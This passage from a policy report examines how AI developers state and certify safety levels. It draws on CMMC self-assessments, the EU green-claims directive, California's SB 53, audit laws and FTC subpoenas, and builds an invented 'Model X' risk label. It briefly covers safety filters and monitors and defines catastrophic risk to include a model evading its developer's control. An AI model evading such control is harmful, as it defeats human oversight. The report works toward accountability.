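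*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports another objection, from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. Davies called compliance "a point-in-time check" and wanted continuous checking that keeps pace with attackers. This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, but a self-assessment is also a point-in-time check, and a less reliable one. The assessment firms asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules. The firms have a commercial interest in the answer, but Davies agreed that the department still needed one.

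More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's consultation supported the pause. By late October, the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for fixing the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which most respondents had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. The survey came from Redspin, which sells these assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors.

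The Department of Defense dropped the "Low" label from its contract clause when it rewrote its security clauses, effective 1 February 2026, through *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* notes that the new version removes all references to Basic assessments, because self-assessments now come under CMMC. Five months later, the department went back to relying mainly on self-assessments, but the clause no longer included the label that showed officials how little to trust them.

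An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to certify (the White House accord covers six). But if it required certification before there were enough competent assessors, it could still end up suspending the requirement, leaving only developers' own ratings.

### Labels that need a scheme behind them

The European Union instead restricts the use of labels for environmental claims. Directive (EU) 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, bans companies from displaying a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. A company can no longer print a green leaf of its own design on packaging and let shoppers assume that another organisation awarded it.

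The directive also defines what counts as a scheme. A scheme's requirements must be public and open to any company able to meet them, and its owner must consult experts and other interested parties when developing them. A third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the company, must monitor compliance. The scheme must be able to suspend or withdraw the label. These rules cover most of this report's conditions for a certified level, but they set no fixed period of validity.

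The directive also covers overclaims of strength, scope and time. Companies may not call a product "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. They may not describe a whole product as recycled when only the packaging is. A claim about future performance needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must regularly check progress.

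None of this applies to a developer that rates its model "low risk", since that is not a sustainability label. A big practical advantage of a similar rule for AI is that an official could enforce it by checking whether a scheme exists and whether the developer belongs to it, without working out whether the model is safe.

The requirements for certification could be trivial, as with any certificate. There is also no established scheme for certifying catastrophic risk from AI, so a ban on all uncertified levels would remove Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratings without replacing them. It would make more sense to reserve "certified" and any official-looking badge for levels that an outsider has confirmed, and to let developers publish their own levels labelled as estimates.

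### California's ban on misleading statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

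The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

A statement does not break the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A large developer that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 18 hours of revenue. The penalty alone would do little to deter a developer that expected to gain much from a false claim, although a public finding that it had misled people about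 a catastrophe could hurt it much more.

The good-faith exception would probably protect many of the overclaims that reviewers have found. Even if Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" falls within the Act, the company could argue that the claim was sincere and reasonable. Its February rating for non-novel weapons is a harder case, because a court might ask whether a reasonable developer would have checked that its filters were running before publishing the rating.

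The developer holds most of the evidence needed to prove that a statement was unreasonable. SB 53 helps a little. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general could later compare the two versions.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind the Act. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to check their claims. The report treats California as still at the start of this work, with decisions to make about how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also finds that the state needs to strengthen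 its capacity for evaluation, without which it will be harder to check companies' claims.

### Audit laws, the AI Office and the FTC

Other states have begun to require or regulate the checking. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, lists what they passed in 2026:

- Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.
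- California will convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and will set up a public registry. Nobody outside the registry may offer or conduct an AI audit.
- Virginia told a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors.

Illinois' law goes further than the White House accord because it is binding. California's registry comes close to reserving the word "audit". This could discourage unqualified firms from selling audits, but it could also encourage assessors to call the same work a "review" to avoid registering, unless the state defines an audit by what the assessor does.

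The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists its main powers as demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. A provider that gives the Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million. But this penalty is for misleading the Office when it asks for information, so it would not apply to a vague rating in a press release, even though such a rating may mislead many more people.

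The FTC can act against deceptive claims to the public under consumer law that long predates AI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

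An inquiry gives a public body the power to compare what developers said about their safeguards with what their staff knew, though it does not mean that either company deceived anyone. Outside reviewers have mostly been able to make this comparison only by invitation. The agency could also apply its reasonable-basis rule to safety levels.

### Careful or quiet

Supporters of penalties can point to MORSECORP. The company left its published score unchanged for eight months after learning of the −142, and corrected it only after prosecutors became involved. One case can't show how contractors behave in general, but here a subpoena seems to have prompted a correction when an accurate outside finding had not. Penalties also give a company's lawyers a reason to ask what a claim is based on before the company publishes it, which could catch unintentional overclaims that nobody inside the company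 would otherwise question.

The opposing argument is that a developer can avoid making false statements by saying less, or by being too vague to be proved wrong. Suppose a developer has tested its filter properly and found that it blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests, but there is a one-in-five chance that a later test will show the figure was too high. If every figure that proves wrong brings a $1 million fine, publishing this one costs $200,000 on average. The developer could avoid that risk by calling the filter "highly effective", which nobody can prove wrong, but readers would then learn less and the filter would be no better.

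A law that penalises only claims without a reasonable basis avoids much of this problem. The developer that ran a proper test can publish its 95 per cent figure without risking a penalty, even if the figure turns out to be wrong, while one that guessed cannot. SB 53's exception works roughly this way. But a developer with a thousand pages of test results can usually find some basis for a favourable reading, and an outsider may struggle to show that it is unreasonable.

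Fear of penalties might also stop companies from looking for problems. The consultant's report gave prosecutors a date by which MORSECORP knew its score was wrong, and another contractor might conclude that it is safer not to hire a consultant. The False Claims Act partly addresses this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. AI developers can stay ignorant more easily, because no law lists every fault they should have looked for. A regulator interested in safety incidents can start with the filter failure that Anthropic published, but a rival that never looked for failures would have none to disclose.

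Martino Lena thinks that EU rules already allow this kind of silence, since a provider can comply "while disclosing little". Some of the choices that matter most would not count as false statements. For instance, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. That choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but counting refusals as failures would have produced a lower capability score that was equally accurate on its own terms. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and have every developer state its choice at each one. Some developers would no doubt reply with boilerplate, but readers would notice an empty answer to a specific question more easily than an omission from a long report.

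Defence contractors can't easily stay silent or vague about their security. Those that need a self-assessment have to post one to win the contract, and they have to give a score based on the same 110 controls as everyone else. A truthful low score would still have amounted to MORSECORP admitting a breach of contract, because its contracts required all the controls. But only the department and the contractor could see the scores, so a low one would at least not have attracted publicity.

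AI has no agreed equivalent of the 110 controls, and a regulator that invented one too early might reward developers for ticking boxes. The regulator could start by asking for narrower facts that every developer can report, such as what share of internal traffic its monitors check, which models a rating excludes, and when staff last confirmed that each filter was running. Penalties for false answers would be much less likely to make developers vague, because the law would require an answer and a wrong one would be fairly easy to prove. The law could also reduce the penalty for a developer that finds its own mistake and corrects it within, say, 30 days, compared with the eleven months MORSECORP took.

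## How to word a safety level

Someone has to decide which facts the reader of a safety level needs before a regulator can ask every developer for the same ones. An invented example helps identify them.

In June, a developer wants to announce that "Model X is low risk for cyberattacks". In March, its staff sent version 1 of the model 300 requests for help with an attack. An outside firm then tested version 1 for three weeks through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model. Neither test got useful help from the model, and both ran with the developer's usual filters on. In May, the developer released version 2, which nobody has tested for cyberattacks.

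### From an announcement to an estimate

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. For Model X, the claim goes well beyond the tests. By the rule of three, the 300 trials suggest that version 1 would have helped with fewer than 1 per cent of similar requests. But the announcement covers version 2 as well, and expert attackers who would word their requests more cleverly than the testers did. It also calls the risk "low", which is a judgement about harm, and neither test measured harm.

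The developer doesn't have to keep quiet until it has tested version 2. If the update was small, it can reasonably expect the new version to behave much like the old one, and it can publish an indicative level:

> We estimate that version 2 of Model X, used through our public service, is low risk for cyberattacks by people with little hacking skill. Our evidence is weak because we have tested only version 1.

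A careful reader would want to know more than this, so the developer could attach a short label.

| Field | Entry for Model X |
|---|---|
| Claim | Low risk: gives people with little hacking skill hardly more help with an attack than a search engine would |
| System and version | Version 2, public service, filters on |
| Assessors | The developer's staff and one outside firm |
| Access | Staff: full access. Firm: three weeks with version 1 through the API, no internal records |
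| Payment and editing | The developer paid the firm a fixed fee and could correct factual errors but not change conclusions |
| Confidence | Weak. Version 1 gave no useful help in 300 trials; version 2 is untested |
| Not tested | Version 2 (no time yet); skilled attackers (outside the claim); the model without filters (firm refused access) |
| Valid until | 30 September, or any earlier change to the model, its filters or its tools |

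### What each field is for

The claim comes first because "low" has no agreed meaning. A reader who knows that the developer is comparing Model X with a search engine can at least question that comparison. The version and settings matter because a result may not hold if either changes. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, lists both as minimum information for any evaluation, along with the evaluator's method, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest.

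Naming the outside firm without saying what it could access would make the label sound more impressive than it should. Readers might assume the firm had checked the developer's 300 trials, when it had never seen them.

The payment entry also needs some detail. A fixed fee stops the developer from paying more for a good result, but the firm may still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields usually treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's annual fees. A fuller label could give the developer's share of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors and respond to draft conclusions, with the responses kept on record, so the label should state what kind of editing the developer could do.

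A claim is easy to confuse with the confidence placed in it. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. The forecast is the claim, and the 95 per cent is how far to trust the forecaster. They add that a developer can often get more confidence by claiming less, as Model X's developer did when it limited its claim to people with little hacking skill.

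The 95 per cent confidence figure from the 300 trials applies only to how often version 1 helps with similar requests. Writing "low risk (95% confidence)" would be an overclaim, because the calculation doesn't cover version 2 or people who ask in other ways.

Developers will probably find the "not tested" field the least comfortable to fill in. *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks outside evaluators to acknowledge whatever their definition of the thing they are measuring leaves out. The guide covers only tests that a computer can mark, and it lists six kinds of evaluation that it omits, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents that use tools, and studies of whether a model helps people more than an internet search does. A developer could use that list as a prompt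 when filling in the field.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give the reason for each exclusion, such as a lack of resources or a refusal of access. On Model X's label, readers should treat "no time yet" quite differently from "firm refused access". Auditors will probably fill the first gap later, but the developer chose the second, and readers may want to ask why.

The label can stay short because not everyone needs the same detail. ISED suggests giving the public enough to understand a result, and sharing sensitive material only with developers and trusted bodies such as governments. Readers who see the entry "skilled attackers" learn that there is a gap, but not how to exploit it.

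### What certification would take

The label already gives a version, a scope and an end date. To turn the estimate into a certified level, the developer would still have to:

- publish its criteria, including what result would have led it to rate Model X higher than "low"
- give the outside firm the transcripts of the 300 trials, and have it test version 2 and judge whether the evidence meets the criteria
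- agree that the firm, or another outside body, can withdraw the level.

The second step would take the most work. The third might be harder for the developer to accept, because the developer could lose the level at an awkward time, such as the week of a product launch.

The developer could get something certified sooner by claiming less. The firm could check the transcripts in a few days and confirm that version 1 gave no useful help in 300 trials in March. That finding would be sound, but customers would have little use for it because the developer no longer offers version 1.

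### Levels that lapse automatically

If version 1 had held a certified level in April, someone would have had to decide in May whether that level still applied. Brundage and colleagues propose what they call live certification, in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also define which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new assessment. After a material change, the level would be flagged or downgraded until an assessor had reviewed it.

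There are precedents, such as in aviation, where an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate. But airlines change their operations much less often than AI developers update their models, and AI has no agreed test of when a change is material. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed, among questions for further research, when and how developers should update their safety arguments after release, and Brundage and colleagues still found no consensus in 2026.

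The strictest rule would end a level after any change to the model. If each review takes three weeks and the developer updates the model every four weeks, the model has a valid level for only one week in four. If the developer updates it every two weeks, the model never has a valid level. Customers would soon learn to ignore a level that was so rarely valid.

Leaving the decision to the developer has the opposite problem, because the developer gains by calling a change minor. A reasonable compromise would be to agree on a short set of tests in advance and rerun it after every update. The level would lapse if the results fell outside agreed limits. The assessor should compare each new version with the one it originally examined, not just with the previous one, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

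Brundage and colleagues would also check each thing as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review its releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

A lapse means only that nobody currently vouches for the old conclusion, not that the model has become dangerous. No outside body can enforce the lapse of an indicative level, but if the label lists version 2 and the service now runs version 3, readers can see that the label is out of date.

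### The weakest necessary premise

The developer called its evidence for Model X weak even though 300 clean trials are fairly good evidence about version 1. It was applying the rule that a conclusion gets no higher a grade than its weakest necessary premise. *Rules for Plausible Reasoning* (Walton, 1992) attributes a version of this rule to the philosopher Nicholas Rescher.

The estimate for Model X needs three premises:

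| Premise | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 gave no useful help with typical requests | 300 trials | Strong |
| Unskilled attackers won't find much better ways of asking than the testers did | Three weeks of outside testing | Moderate |
| Version 2 behaves like version 1 | The developer's expectation | Weak |

If any of these premises is false, the argument fails, so its grade is "weak". Running another 3,000 trials on version 1 would not raise the grade. Repeating both tests on version 2 would remove the need for the third premise and raise the grade to "moderate". After that, the developer would need to look harder for ways around its filters.

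The weakest-premise rule can be too generous, however, because each uncertain premise adds to the doubt. Barrett and colleagues calculated the effect for a fragment of a safety argument about cyberattacks, using illustrative confidence levels of 60, 90 and 80 per cent for three premises. The rule would give the conclusion 60 per cent. Multiplying the three levels gives 43 per cent, and the figure fell to about 20 per cent after Barrett and colleagues allowed for doubts about the reasoning that connected the premises. Reaching 95 per cent for the whole fragment would have required 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven parts.

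Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defends the weakest-link rule against this kind of calculation. If an engineer relies on 100 independent measurements and each is 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent. Engineers still use such measurements to size a girder without hesitating. But they normally add a safety margin, so the bridge will stand even if a few measurements are slightly off. The argument for Model X has no such margin, because it needs all three premises. It seems safer to treat the weakest grade as a ceiling, and to go lower when several premises are doubtful.

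### Independent lines of support

A stronger objection is that more than one argument can support a conclusion. Suppose the developer offers Model X only to 40 business customers whose identities it has checked, and staff review everything those customers ask. Even if version 2 could help with an attack, an unskilled attacker would struggle to get access to it. If the evidence for these controls is moderate, it would be wrong to grade the whole case "weak" just because nobody has tested version 2, since the argument from these controls doesn't depend on how version 2 behaves.

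Walton changes the rule to deal with such cases. Each separate argument gets the grade of its weakest premise, and the conclusion gets the grade of the best argument. In one of Walton's examples, a passer-by reports smoke at a university and the fire chief reports a fire. The passer-by's report is very plausible (0.9), but the step from that report to a fire is not (0.2). The fire chief's report gets 0.6, and the step from it to a fire gets 0.8. The arguments score 0.2 and 0.6, so the conclusion that there is a fire gets 0.6. By this rule, the case for Model X would be "moderate".

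It is less clear whether two moderate arguments should add up to a strong one. Pollock thinks that depends on how they are related. Two witnesses who report the same event are more convincing than one if they speak independently. But in a community where people tend to confirm each other's stories only when those stories are invented, a second witness would make the story less believable.

The developer's 300 trials and the firm's three-week test both used version 1 with its filters on, so the update undermines both. Before raising the grade because of a second argument, an assessor should explain why the two arguments are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

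### Objections to labels

Many readers will remember "low risk" and forget the rest of the label. ExecutiveGov reports that draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to qualify their claims and not to extend benchmark results beyond their intended scope. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, a response to that draft, points out that people without technical training increasingly use benchmark results for important decisions and may not understand the caveats. The experiments with the IPCC's terms suggest that a definition printed elsewhere doesn't help much.

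The developer can make the qualifier harder to drop by putting it inside the grade. "Developer's estimate: low risk" is only two words longer than "low risk", and a journalist in a hurry may well copy it whole. The developer could also use that wording everywhere, including in its advertisements. Some headline writers will still drop the first two words, but the developer won't have made the overclaim itself.

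Developers may also treat "indicative" as a disclaimer, prominently announcing whatever they like and pointing to the label when someone complains. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", and a label could make a company's own rating look more official than it is. This would be a good reason to reject labels if they lowered the standard for what a developer may claim, but an indicative level that goes beyond its evidence is still an overclaim. A label can also make overclaims easier to catch. If "version 2" appears under "not tested", the developer can't credibly announce that tests have shown version 2 to be safe. Someone still has to check the announcement against the label and hold the developer to it.

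The hardest objection to answer is that labels put candid developers at a disadvantage. Model X's developer lists three gaps, while a rival that publishes only "our models are safe" lists none, so a customer comparing them might prefer the rival.

Fixed fields would help, because an empty one would read "not stated" and the rival's label would contain little else. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) scores public documents in a similar way. Each document gets 0 to 4 in each of eight categories, which are weighted differently and total 100 points. The category for safeguards and remaining risk is worth 18 points. A developer that explains its safeguards well and admits their limits might score 3 out of 4 there, or 13.5 points, while one that reports nothing gets little or no credit. A developer that withholds something and explains why can get partial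 credit.

Samadi's score measures the quality of the document, not the safety of the model, so a developer with a dangerous model and good writers could score well. Samadi therefore states confidence in the evidence separately.

If a company refuses an auditor access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors can. They also suggest a public tracker showing each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, which would make companies with no auditor easy to spot.

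These remedies work only if someone also fills in labels for developers that stay silent. A voluntary scheme would mostly attract developers that were already fairly open, so customers would see only those developers' gaps.
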